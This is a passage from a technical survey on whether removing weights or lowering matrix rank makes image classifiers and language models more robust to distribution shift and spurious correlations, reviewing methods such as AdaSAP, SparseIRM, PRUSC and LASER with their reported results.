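Ordinary pruning that kept 76% of the weights did not change clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.7 points, which supports the early warnings about pruning. AdaSAP did better at every size. With 20% of the weights left, it gained 2.0 points on corrupted images and 0.8 on clean ones. On the logit scale, that gain in clean accuracy would predict only about one extra point on corrupted images, so about half of the improvement there looks like effective robustness.

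The evidence that AdaSAP is more robust than the dense network is weaker. When it kept 77% of the weights, AdaSAP beat the dense network on corrupted images by 0.8 points, but its rise in clean accuracy would predict a gain of about 1.4. The dense network also had ordinary training, so the comparison mixes the effects of pruning and seeking flatness. AdaSAP also takes nearly twice as long as ordinary pruning. Shrinking the ResNet50 to a fifth of its size took 32 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 17 hours for ordinary pruning.

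Measurements of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, give only modest support. Bair and colleagues defined sharpness as the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights can cause. Just after the networks were pruned to about 40% of their weights, sharpness was 0.039 with AdaSAP and 0.044 with Taylor pruning, a standard method. Bair and colleagues measured it before the final stage of training, not in the finished networks whose robustness they report.

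Sharpness is also hard to interpret because two networks that behave identically can differ in sharpness. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but changes how much the loss reacts to a fixed change in the weights. AdaSAP reduces this problem by scaling the changes to the size of the weights.

Ueno and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison because they also used sharpness-aware training on their dense networks. On corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the dense network scored 44.6%, while their best pruned network scored 44.5% at 80% sparsity and 43.2% at 90%. Pruning therefore seems to add no robustness when both networks are trained to find flat minima.

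They also tested the effect of a stronger search for flatness by varying only the size of the weight changes and keeping the same pruning method. Accuracy on corrupted images rose in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and fell by 0.5 in the other. Every difference in accuracy was smaller than the variation between runs, but seven rises out of eight suggest a small, real effect.

Neither study compared all four combinations of dense or pruned networks with or without sharpness-aware training, using the same amount of computation for each. That experiment would show how much of the gain comes from flatness and whether pruning adds anything further.

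### A large learning rate as a common cause

The fourth explanation is that pruning and robustness go together because something earlier in training causes both. Barsbey and colleagues propose that this cause is the learning rate. They trained dense networks that differed only in learning rate, usually until the networks fitted the training data perfectly. They then measured accuracy on test data where a spurious correlation no longer held. They also measured prunability, the share of this accuracy that remained after removing 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the network without retraining.

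Their datasets pair a simple, misleading feature with a harder, reliable one. In Double MNIST, for example, each image shows two digits. The left digit determines the label, but the brighter right digit matches the label in 97.5% of the training images. Across these datasets, larger learning rates raised both robustness and prunability, until training broke down. The learning rate could change test accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points, and it mattered more in larger networks. On their version of Colored MNIST, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a simple fully connected network and 31 for a ResNet50. A transformer trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, showed the same pattern.

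Barsbey and colleagues also varied the batch size, several kinds of regularisation and the strength of sharpness-aware training. A large learning rate matched or beat all of these at combining robustness with prunability. Because the researchers changed the learning rate directly, their results are good evidence that a large one causes both properties. The robust networks were dense, so pruning can't have made them robust.

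Their proposed mechanism depends on the few training examples that break the spurious correlation. It works like this:

1. Early in training, the network learns the simple, misleading feature. It gets most examples right and gets the exceptions wrong.
2. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, and the network's output scores grow with them. All its predictions become more confident, including the wrong ones.
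3. The loss on a correct prediction shrinks towards zero as confidence grows, but the loss on a wrong one keeps rising.
4. The exceptions then dominate the total loss, so the next updates push the network away from the misleading feature.

The arithmetic is simple for a task with two classes. Suppose the network prefers the class suggested by the misleading feature by a margin m, and training multiplies its scores by k. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

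loss on an ordinary example = ln(1 + e^(−km)) ≈ e^(−km)

loss on an exception = ln(1 + e^(km)) ≈ km

for large k. The ratio of the second to the first grows like km·e^(km). In a dataset where one example in 40 is an exception and m = 1, the exceptions account for 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. The effect is much the same as giving the exceptions extra weight by hand. With a small learning rate, the scores grow more slowly and this pressure is weaker, so the network can keep using the misleading feature and memorise the exceptions one by one.

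The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Among ResNet18 networks, those in which the exceptions reached a larger share of the loss at some point in training had higher test accuracy. This is only a correlation, and a larger learning rate also changes many other things. To test the mechanism, researchers could keep the learning rate large but stop the output scores from growing, so that no prediction becomes very confident. If the robustness disappeared, confident errors would be the likely cause.

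It is also uncertain how far this explains resistance to corruption, because Barsbey and colleagues tested spurious correlations, not noise or blur. Even their Corrupted CIFAR-10 dataset uses the type of corruption as a misleading clue to the class, so it is a very different test from CIFAR-10-C. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with large learning rates relied less on the background, which suggests that the benefit may extend to ordinary photographs.

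A common cause, such as a large learning rate, can explain why robust networks tend to be easy to prune. But it can't by itself explain why a pruned network is more robust than the dense network it came from, since both began with the same learning rate. Learning-rate rewinding might help explain this, because it returns to the large learning rate after every round of pruning, while fine-tuning stays at the small final rate. To separate the effects of pruning and learning rate, researchers could train dense and pruned networks at several learning rates, with the same number of returns to the large rate, and test them on corrupted images. Any advantage the pruned networks still had could then be due to pruning.

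## Can removing weights stop a network from relying on spurious correlations?

Suppose a model classifies pictures of digits and can use only one feature, either shape or colour. The table shows how often each feature predicts the label correctly in a simplified version of Colored MNIST.

| Feature | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

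A model trained only for accuracy uses colour, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training, and then scores 10% on the test set. The model is almost as small as possible, but its size did not make it use shape instead.

Now add a penalty for features whose relation to the label varies between training sets. Colour has error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, with a variance of 0.0025. Shape has an error rate of 0.25 in both sets, so its variance is zero. If the model minimises its total error plus λ times the variance, the two choices cost

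colour: 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.0025λ

shape: 0.25 + 0.25 + 0

Using shape gives a lower objective value once λ is above 80, and the model then scores 75% on the test set. So limiting a network's size isn't enough to make it use the right feature. A method also needs information about which features to keep, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get it.

### Less biased subnetworks inside biased networks

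A network that mainly uses colour may still have learned something about shape. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, tested whether removing weights could make such a network rely on shape instead. They trained networks on Full Colored MNIST, a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, then searched each one for a subnetwork that recognises digits by shape.

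Ordinary training can't adjust a mask directly, because its entries jump between zero and one and so have no useful gradient. The researchers used the Gumbel-sigmoid trick, which turns each entry into a weighted coin toss. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, give the details. They freeze the network's weights and give weight i an adjustable score πᵢ. At each training step, they draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and calculate

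sᵢ = sigmoid((πᵢ − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)) / τ).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ sets how steep it is. The network uses weight i at that step if sᵢ is above 0.5, which happens with probability sigmoid(πᵢ). A score of 2, for example, keeps the weight 88% of the time. Training updates the score as if the mask entry were sᵢ, which changes smoothly. A small penalty on every score removes weights that don't help reduce the loss.

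Zhang and colleagues found that even networks biased towards colour contained subnetworks that were much less biased. Their functional lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network contains a subnetwork that can do better than the full network on out-of-distribution data.

The main objection is that Zhang and colleagues searched for these subnetworks using data with the same distribution as the test set. Edge-popup's results with random weights show that learning a mask is a powerful form of training, so a mask learned from test-like data could assemble a shape detector that the biased network didn't have. It would help to compare the results with those from learning a mask for an untrained network on the same data, and from training the dense network further on that data. The experiment does show that deleting weights can make a biased network less biased when unbiased data are available.

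In use, such data are usually missing. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), which can learn the mask from the training data:

1. Train the full network.
2. Learn a mask that keeps the loss low while using few weights.
3. Return the surviving weights to their original starting values and train them again.

An "oracle" version uses extra information about the test data in step 2. MRM can also include a penalty for unstable features, as in the worked example.

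MRM can work without such a penalty if the invariant features contain all the information about the label, as Zhang and colleagues assume. Shape is then the most accurate feature, unlike in the earlier case, where a model that chose one feature for accuracy chose colour. Colour can still do harm because many small weights add up. Suppose a linear classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and each of 100 coloured pixels a weight of 0.02. Together the pixels have a weight of 2, so they determine the prediction whenever they disagree with shape. A sparse classifier that keeps shape and five of the pixels gives colour a total weight of only 0.1. For a simple linear case, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the spurious feature takes up enough inputs, a sparse classifier does about as well as a dense one on familiar data and better under shift.

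*SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested MRM on data closer to this assumption. In its version of Full Colored MNIST, the background colour matched the digit in 80% of the images in one training set and 60% in the other, and was random in the test set. Ordinary training reached 62.2% accuracy and MRM reached 81.0%, while a network trained without the correlation reached 94.0%. But on photographed objects pasted onto real scenes, MRM scored 26.7% and ordinary training 27.4%. Wang and colleagues describe MRM as relying on fully exposed out-of-domain data, so some of the 19-point gain on digits may come from extra information.

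MRM also needs the full network to have learned the invariant feature at least a little. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a test in which each image has two rows, and the simpler row predicts the label perfectly in training but not afterwards. Because the full network learned to ignore the other row completely, the subnetworks that MRM found were no better than random guessing at predicting the label from that row.

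### Why training for invariance can fail in a large network

The penalty in the worked example is a simple form of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with Colored MNIST. IRM needs training data from at least two environments, such as different hospitals or, here, sets of images with different links between colour and label. It looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. In practice, it minimises

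L(w) = Σₑ Rₑ(w) + λJ(w),

where Rₑ(w) is the average loss in environment e, and J(w) measures how far the network is from being invariant. Two versions of J are common. IRMv1 adds up the squared gradients of each environment's loss with respect to the final classifier. A zero gradient everywhere means that no small change to the classifier would lower the loss in any environment. REx uses the variance of the losses, as in the worked example.

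In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that this can fail when a model has too many features. Their proof concerns a linear model with invariant, spurious and random features. The random features are noise unrelated to the label.

Suppose there are five invariant features, five spurious ones and 500 random ones, and 200 training examples from each of two environments. Fitting all 400 labels exactly means solving 400 equations, and the spurious and random features alone give the model 505 coefficients to adjust. Unless some examples happen to be redundant, the model can fit every label exactly without using any invariant feature.

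Its loss is then zero in both environments. The penalty is zero too, since no other classifier could do better in either. The correct model, which uses only the five invariant features, has a positive loss because the labels contain some noise. IRM therefore selects the wrong model. Increasing λ doesn't help, because λ multiplies a penalty of zero. Choosing more varied environments doesn't help either.

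By the same argument, pruning after training can remove the features it should keep. If the full model has already fitted the data with spurious and random features, the invariant features may have coefficients close to zero, and a pruning method that removes small weights will delete them.

### Limiting the network while it learns

Zhou and colleagues' solution, SparseIRM, limits the number of weights from the beginning:

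minimise L(w, m) over the weights w and the mask m, with at most K ones in m.

Here L is the IRM objective for the masked network. Trying every mask would take far too long, so the method gives each weight a probability of being kept, with the probabilities summing to at most K. Each step draws a random mask, updates the weights and probabilities together, and scales the probabilities back if their sum exceeds K.

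They also prove that the limit works in the linear model, if K equals the number of invariant features and each environment has enough examples. In the example above, K would be five, and there are about 280 billion ways to choose five of the 510 features. The proof compares the correct choice with two kinds of wrong one:

- If a set includes a spurious feature, its best coefficients differ between the two environments. The penalty stays above zero however much data there is.
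- If a set includes a random feature but no spurious one, it must leave out an invariant feature, and its predictions get worse.

With only five coefficients, the model can't hide either problem by fitting 400 examples exactly. Chance may still favour a wrong set in a small sample, but this becomes less likely as the data grow. According to the theorem, the correct set has the lowest loss with probability at least 1 − δ if each environment has more than

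Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ)

examples, where d is the total number of features, and Q₁ and Q₂ depend on other properties of the problem. Because d appears inside a logarithm, adding many useless features raises the requirement only slowly. The theorem also assumes that every spurious feature changes its relation to the label between the environments. If a misleading feature is equally reliable in all the training data, nothing in the penalty can expose it.

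Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found a mistake in Zhou and colleagues' proof. To bound the effect of limited data, the proof uses an equation that relates the difference between two losses to the distance between two sets of coefficients. The equation doesn't hold in general for an arbitrary set of features and a finite sample, because it omits an error that arises when the chosen features can't fully describe the label, as is the case for most wrong sets.

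Du and Banerjee's corrected proof similarly shows that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of invariant features, but only as the logarithm of the total number of features. However, they had to change the model so that spurious and random features can have different strengths. In Zhou and colleagues' original model, where all spurious and random features have the same strength, the number of examples needed also depends on how many of these features there are.

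They also show that, under the same model, limiting size without the invariance penalty can't isolate the invariant features, even with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues' experiments show the same thing. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with the IRMv1 penalty. "Width" is the number of neurons in each hidden layer of a small fully connected network trained on 50,000 Colored MNIST images. Colored Object shows objects on coloured backgrounds, and CIFARMNIST joins a CIFAR-10 picture, which determines the label, to a misleading digit. The network for both of these datasets is a ResNet-18.

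| Training method | Colored MNIST, width 160 | Colored MNIST, width 640 | Colored Object | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 22.6 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, with a size limit | 20.2 | 23.5 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 68.5 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| IRM with MRM | 68.3 | 69.3 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| SparseIRM | 70.0 | 73.6 | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary, without the spurious feature | 72.9 | 74.5 | 87.9 | 83.7 |

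Adding a size limit to ordinary training raised accuracy by less than three points on every dataset. Adding it to IRM raised accuracy by 13 points on the wider Colored MNIST network and by 15 on Colored Object, where SparseIRM nearly matched a network trained without the spurious feature. This gain was larger with less training data. When trained on 20,000 Colored MNIST images, the width-640 network scored 36.8% with IRM, 53.6% with MRM and 68.5% with SparseIRM.

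The size limit also seems to have prevented the overfitting that the theory predicts. In Zhou and colleagues' version of Full Colored MNIST, 20% of the labels are noise, so a network that uses only shape should score about 80% in training. At width 640, IRM scored 89.8% in training and 57.5% on the test set, while SparseIRM scored 79.2% and 69.5%.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to guess an image's colour from the first network's internal features. It was right 89% of the time with IRM's features, 83% with MRM's and 50% with SparseIRM's. With two equally common colours, 50% is chance, so SparseIRM had removed the colour information rather than giving it less weight.

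The network's smaller size is not enough to explain this, because a dense network with a similar number of weights does worse than one with a learned mask. The published algorithm keeps half the weights, which leaves the width-640 network with about 330,000. A dense network of width 390 has about 305,000, and it scored 63.2% with IRM, compared with 73.6% for SparseIRM.

The theorem may not explain why SparseIRM works. Half of the width-640 network is still 330,000 weights for 50,000 images, so the limit is far looser than the one in the proof. The theorem is also about choosing features for a linear classifier, whereas SparseIRM removes weights in earlier layers and, as Du and Banerjee point out, leaves the final classifier dense. Drawing random masks at each step adds noise to training, which may itself reduce overfitting.

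Du and Banerjee's own method is closer to the theorem because it makes the final classifier sparse. It uses iterative hard thresholding, which keeps the classifier's largest weights after each training step and sets the rest to zero. They tested it on the same kind of combined images as CIFARMNIST, removing 12% of the weights. Thresholding scored 62.4%, compared with 57.3% for SparseIRM's masks and 52.9% for IRM alone. It took 4% longer than ordinary training, while the masks took 23% longer. A size limit without the penalty again had no effect (44.8% vs. 44.9%).

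Thresholding, the simpler method, isn't always more accurate. On the Full Colored MNIST test set, Du and Banerjee's networks scored 63.0% with thresholding and 65.2% with SparseIRM's masks. The masked network reached 92.2% in training, far above the 73.1% of a network trained without the spurious feature, so it was still fitting noise or colour. Yet it beat IRM alone by six points on the test set, so preventing overfitting can't fully explain the improvement.

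### Other clues about what to remove

IRM needs training data that has already been sorted into environments. Wang and colleagues' SFP (spurious feature-targeted pruning) and Le and colleagues' PRUSC (pruning spurious correlations) try to work without that sorting. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) uses known domains, but it compares how each domain's data would change individual weights.

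| Method | Information needed besides class labels | When it removes weights |
|---|---|---|
| MRM | None, or test-like data in the oracle version | After training, followed by retraining |
| SparseIRM | Two or more labelled environments | During training |
| SFP | Some training examples without the spurious feature, and their approximate share | During training |
| PRUSC | None, but spurious features must form clusters inside the network | After training, followed by fine-tuning |
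| Domain-Aware Pruning | Two or more labelled domains | After training, with no retraining |

**SFP** uses the loss on each example as its clue. A biased network quickly learns the examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, so those examples tend to have a low loss. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for "low" at the average loss minus

p₀(p₁ − p₀)(1 − σ),

where p₁ is the share of examples with the spurious feature, p₀ is the share without it, and σ measures how much the two groups' features overlap. With an 80/20 split and no overlap, the threshold is 0.12 below the average. For examples under the threshold, SFP adds a charge on the features they activate, which weakens the parts of the network that respond to them. An example can also have a low loss because its digit is very clear, so the method is likely to weaken some useful features too.

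On Full Colored MNIST, SFP scored 84.3%, compared with 81.0% for MRM and 62.2% for ordinary training. SFP combined with REx reached 93.4%, compared with 87.8% for REx alone. The gains on photographed objects were much smaller. SFP raised accuracy from 59.2% to 61.0% with coloured backgrounds and from 27.4% to 28.4% with real scenes. Networks trained on unbiased data scored 75.8% and 45.5% on these tests, so SFP closed about 11% of the gap in the first and 6% in the second.

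**PRUSC** starts by clustering a trained dense network's internal representations of the training images. Le and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 1% of the training images show blond men, and sorted its representations into eight clusters. On average, 97.3% of the images in a cluster shared the same gender, slightly more than the 97.0% that shared the same hair-colour label. The network had organised the images by gender without being given gender labels.

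PRUSC learns a mask that breaks up these clusters. For an image with internal representation z, the added loss is

−Σ ln[exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ))],

where each z⁺ represents an image of the same class from a different cluster, and each z⁻ represents an image from the same cluster. Minimising this contrastive loss brings images of a class together across clusters and pushes images in the same cluster apart. Le and colleagues then fine-tune the remaining weights on a subset of the training data, chosen to balance the classes and clusters.

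The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, after PRUSC removed about half the weights of a ResNet-50. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside many of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones. For comparison, the table also includes two methods that need group labels. Group DRO concentrates training on the worst group, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups.

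| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| PRUSC | No | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
| DFR | Yes | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

PRUSC therefore does about as well as the methods that use group labels on CelebA, but not on Waterbirds. It can also reduce accuracy for some groups. When Le and colleagues divided the CelebA images by hair colour and age instead of gender, PRUSC lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 82.0%.

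How much of the gain comes from removing weights? Le and colleagues tested the steps separately, using a ResNet-18 on CelebA:

| Steps applied to the trained network | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pruning, then fine-tuning | 41.8 |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss, no fine-tuning | 43.7 |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss, then fine-tuning (PRUSC) | 89.6 |
| No pruning, fine-tuning only | 78.9 |
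| No pruning, fine-tuning with the contrastive loss | 67.4 |

The dense network started at about 50%, so fine-tuning on balanced data achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement without removing any weights. Ordinary pruning, which keeps the weights that help accuracy, cancelled all the benefit of fine-tuning. We would expect this from the worked example if the weights most useful for accuracy are those that detect gender.

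PRUSC's further gain of 11 points may come from the mask, but the experiment did not include a dense network that was first trained with the contrastive loss and then fine-tuned without it, as PRUSC's subnetwork was. A large learning rate can also reduce a dense network's reliance on spurious features. Le and colleagues trained theirs at a constant rate of 0.001, so a better-tuned dense network might have scored higher.

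**Domain-Aware Pruning** scores each weight by how often data from different domains would push it in opposite directions. If every domain would push the weight in the same direction, it probably supports a feature that works in all of them. For each pair of domains, the method multiplies the signs of the two pushes, which gives +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The sensitivity score S is minus the average of these products.

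With three training domains there are three pairs. If all three domains agree, S is −1. If two want to raise the weight and one wants to lower it, the products are +1, −1 and −1, so S is +1/3. Sazdar and colleagues average S over time to reduce noise and then adjust the weight's mask score λ:

adjusted score = λ − αS.

Agreement raises the score, disagreement lowers it, and α sets the size of the change. The network keeps the weights whose adjusted score is positive, and their values never change.

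Sazdar and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 networks and tested each on the domain left out of its training. The next table compares their method with magnitude pruning, again without retraining. OfficeHome contains 65 object classes in four domains.

| Sparsity | PACS, domain-aware (%) | PACS, magnitude (%) | OfficeHome, domain-aware (%) | OfficeHome, magnitude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.8 | 84.2 | 69.0 | 67.6 |
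| 40% | 87.8 | 84.3 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 82.3 | 65.9 | 63.2 |
| 80% | 86.0 | 46.9 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

The dense network scored 67.7% on OfficeHome. For PACS, the paper gives its accuracy as 85.7% in one place and 84.4% in another, so the gain at 40% sparsity is either 2.1 or 3.4 points. At 80% sparsity, the pruned network still matches or beats the dense one on PACS but loses more than five points on OfficeHome. (On PACS it also withstood most adversarial attacks better.)

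These are the two datasets with the clearest gains. At 40% sparsity, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the larger DomainNet, but fell by 0.6 on VLCS and by 3.1 on TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photos from different locations. Average accuracy across all five datasets was 65.9%, compared with 65.7% for the dense networks. Sazdar and colleagues write that 80% sparse networks keep over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy, but the averages they report at that sparsity (62.2% vs. 65.7%) work out to about 95%.

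Dense networks can gain as much from other methods. SWAD, a training method that looks for flat solutions, scored 88.1% on PACS and 70.6% on OfficeHome without removing any weights, slightly better than the best pruned networks in the table.

Sazdar and colleagues also pruned networks trained with CORAL, a method that makes feature statistics more similar across domains. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.7% at 60% sparsity. But the paper's comparison of dense methods lists CORAL at 68.6% on the same dataset, so pruning may only have made up for a weak starting network. With MIRO, which keeps features close to those of the pretrained network, pruning raised OfficeHome accuracy by at most 0.4 points and lowered it by 5.6 points at 80% sparsity.

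The gains at low sparsity also seem unlikely to come from removing domain-specific weights. When Sazdar and colleagues set α to zero, so that the method ignored disagreement between domains, accuracy barely changed at low sparsity. Using that disagreement made a clear difference only at higher sparsity, where it reduced the loss of accuracy. The gains at low sparsity may therefore come from learning any mask on the training domains, which is a form of extra training. Training a dense network further on the same images would test whether removing weights adds any benefit beyond the extra training.

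## Does lowering the rank of weight matrices help in the same way?

Lowering rank can help under distribution shift, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for sparsity. Diffenderfer and colleagues alone compared 775 image classifiers on CIFAR-10-C. The main experiments on rank measured question answering, resistance to deliberate attack or performance on ordinary test data, and only a few recent ones tested a shift directly. They also cover three different operations:

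- Truncating a trained matrix keeps its largest singular values and sets the rest to zero, with no further training.
- Training under a rank limit stops a matrix from using many directions while the network is still learning.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to each frozen weight matrix. The sum usually has full rank, so LoRA limits the change to the model and not the model itself.

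### When truncation helps and when it hurts

A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 could multiply an input's first number by 10 and leave the second unchanged. Truncating it to rank one would replace the second number with zero.

| Input | Full output | Output after truncation | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | 1% |
| (1, 20), after a shift | (10, 20) | (10, 0) | 80% |

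In general, truncating a matrix to rank k removes

σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ for every i above k

from its output. The singular value σᵢ is fixed, but vᵢ·x, the size of the input along that direction, depends on the data. A direction that hardly matters in training can therefore dominate the output after a shift. If the 20 is noise, truncation protects the network from it. If the 20 is the signal, truncation destroys it.

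You can't tell from the singular values which case applies. Researchers often report the "energy" that truncation keeps, which is the retained share of the sum of squared singular values, but here it is 99% for both inputs.

### Truncating language models

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that truncating a single matrix can make a language model much more accurate on some tasks. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), works on transformers. These models alternate attention layers, which combine information from different words, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The search mostly covers the feed-forward layers:

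1. Choose one feed-forward matrix and truncate it to a share of its full rank, from 90% down to 1%.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on 20% of a labelled dataset.
3. Repeat for both feed-forward matrices in every layer and for seven levels of truncation.
4. Test the best version on the other 80% of the dataset.

For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, that makes 28 × 2 × 7 = 392 candidates. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after LASER.

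| Dataset and task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: recall a fact | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA: answer a multi-step question | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER: judge a claim true or false | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Bios Gender: infer gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Bios Profession: infer profession | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
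| TruthfulQA: judge common misconceptions | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning: does one sentence follow from another? | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| WikidataQA: complete a fact | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| Average gain (points) | 3.3 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The best truncations were often extreme. On CounterFact, GPT-J did best with only 1% of the rank of one matrix in its last layer.

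These gains are only loosely related to distribution shift. LASER chooses which matrix to truncate using labelled examples from the same dataset as the test questions, so it adapts a model to a known task rather than preparing it for an unknown one. The best matrix also depends on the task. In GPT-J, it is in layer 27 for CounterFact, layer 24 for FEVER and layer 14 for Bios Gender. Truncation also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text from the Pile, the collection it was trained on, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

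The result closest to robustness comes from CounterFact, which has three wordings of each question. Among questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, LASER raised the share answered correctly in all three wordings by about 25 percentage points. It also helped most with facts that appear rarely in the Pile. In image classifiers, by contrast, Hooker and colleagues found that heavy pruning mostly disturbed predictions on unusual images.

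Low rank may not be essential to the effect, and perhaps weakening certain late layers by other means helps as well. When Sharma and colleagues set the smallest weights in GPT-J's late feed-forward layers to zero, accuracy on CounterFact improved by a similar amount. Removing a whole layer sometimes worked better than keeping it intact, though it did worse than truncation.

### Why weakening a layer can improve answers

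On the CounterFact questions that LASER corrected, GPT-J had often answered with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the matrix's directions with small singular values, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that these directions hold conflicting answers, which combine to produce a common word.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) argue more specifically, in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, that feed-forward layers learn which word usually follows the last one, while attention layers learn to use the rest of the sentence. Given the text "Madrid is located in", the Pythia-1B model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. After LASER, these became 3% and 30%. But "the" could also be correct, since the sentence could continue "the centre of Spain", so some of LASER's gain on factual questions may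 come from making a model answer immediately.

They also ran a controlled experiment with a real distribution shift. They trained a small transformer on sequences of characters that contained a trigger character. The character after the trigger was equally likely to be a target character, which differed from sequence to sequence, or a fixed noise character. The model could work out the target only by looking back through the sequence. In the test, the noise character no longer followed the trigger.

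The full model still predicted noise about half the time. Without its second feed-forward layer, it gave the target a probability of about 98%. That layer had stored the link between the trigger and the noise, which was useful in training. After the shift, the layer contributed only error, so removing it helped, as in the favourable case of the worked example.

### Later work on truncation

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, made LASER's search faster. For each singular value, they calculate

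∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ,

where L is the loss and G is its gradient with respect to the whole matrix. This gives the effect of a small change in σᵢ without having to truncate anything. They use it to pick a few promising matrices. Oddly, their rule favours matrices with negative values, although by this formula a negative value means that shrinking σᵢ slightly would raise the loss. They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncate each block separately.

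With a full search, splitting the matrices increased GPT-J's average gain across the eight datasets from 8.2 to 11.9 points. Most of that increase came from Epistemic Reasoning, where accuracy rose from 38.3% with ordinary LASER to 62.9% with splitting. The other seven datasets each improved by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

Even the large gain may not reflect better reasoning. The task has two possible answers, and both GPT-J and RoBERTa scored 37.1% before truncation. Since 37.1 and 62.9 add up to 100, the models may have given the same answer to every question. Truncation may then have switched GPT-J to the other answer.

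A faster version, which used 100 labelled examples to choose the truncation, was 52 times as fast as LASER on average and gained 9.2 points. Sreeram and colleagues think so few examples are enough because adaptation depends mainly on the format of the questions. This is useful for someone with a specific task, but it again suggests that truncation tunes a model to a task.

Two papers show that small singular directions can also be essential. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) concerns the matrix that turns a language model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. Removing the smallest 20% of its directions raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random ones. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), truncating all the main matrices of a small network to rank 50 kept about 88%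 of the energy but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy began to recover only at rank 80 to 100. LASER avoids this kind of collapse partly by changing one matrix at a time and checking the result.

### Truncating only what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained matrix W₀ into W. Truncating the difference, W − W₀, removes part of what the model learned in fine-tuning but keeps what it learned in pretraining. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tested whether this removes spurious correlations.

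They fine-tuned three language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks. In CivilComments, mentions of certain identity groups correlate with the label "toxic". In the other three tasks, two texts that share many words are usually labeled as matching. They measured the accuracy gap between examples that fit these shortcuts and examples that don't.

Keeping only the largest 5–20% of the directions in each update narrowed the gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and task, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. (A 68% reduction is about threefold, not the fivefold reduction mentioned in the abstract.) Keeping random directions, or only the smallest, worked less well. Truncation needs no labels, but choosing how much to keep does, because the researchers used accuracy on test groups of equal size to pick the best level.

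Truncation also moves a model back towards its pretrained state, which alone may reduce the gap. Sun and Troitskii show this with film reviews in which a marker appears in every negative review and no positive one. Fine-tuning on these reviews lowered accuracy on balanced data from about 87% to 51%, and truncation helped only by undoing the fine-tuning. They accept that some of their other gains may have the same cause. Shrinking the whole update evenly, without removing any direction, would be a good way to test this.

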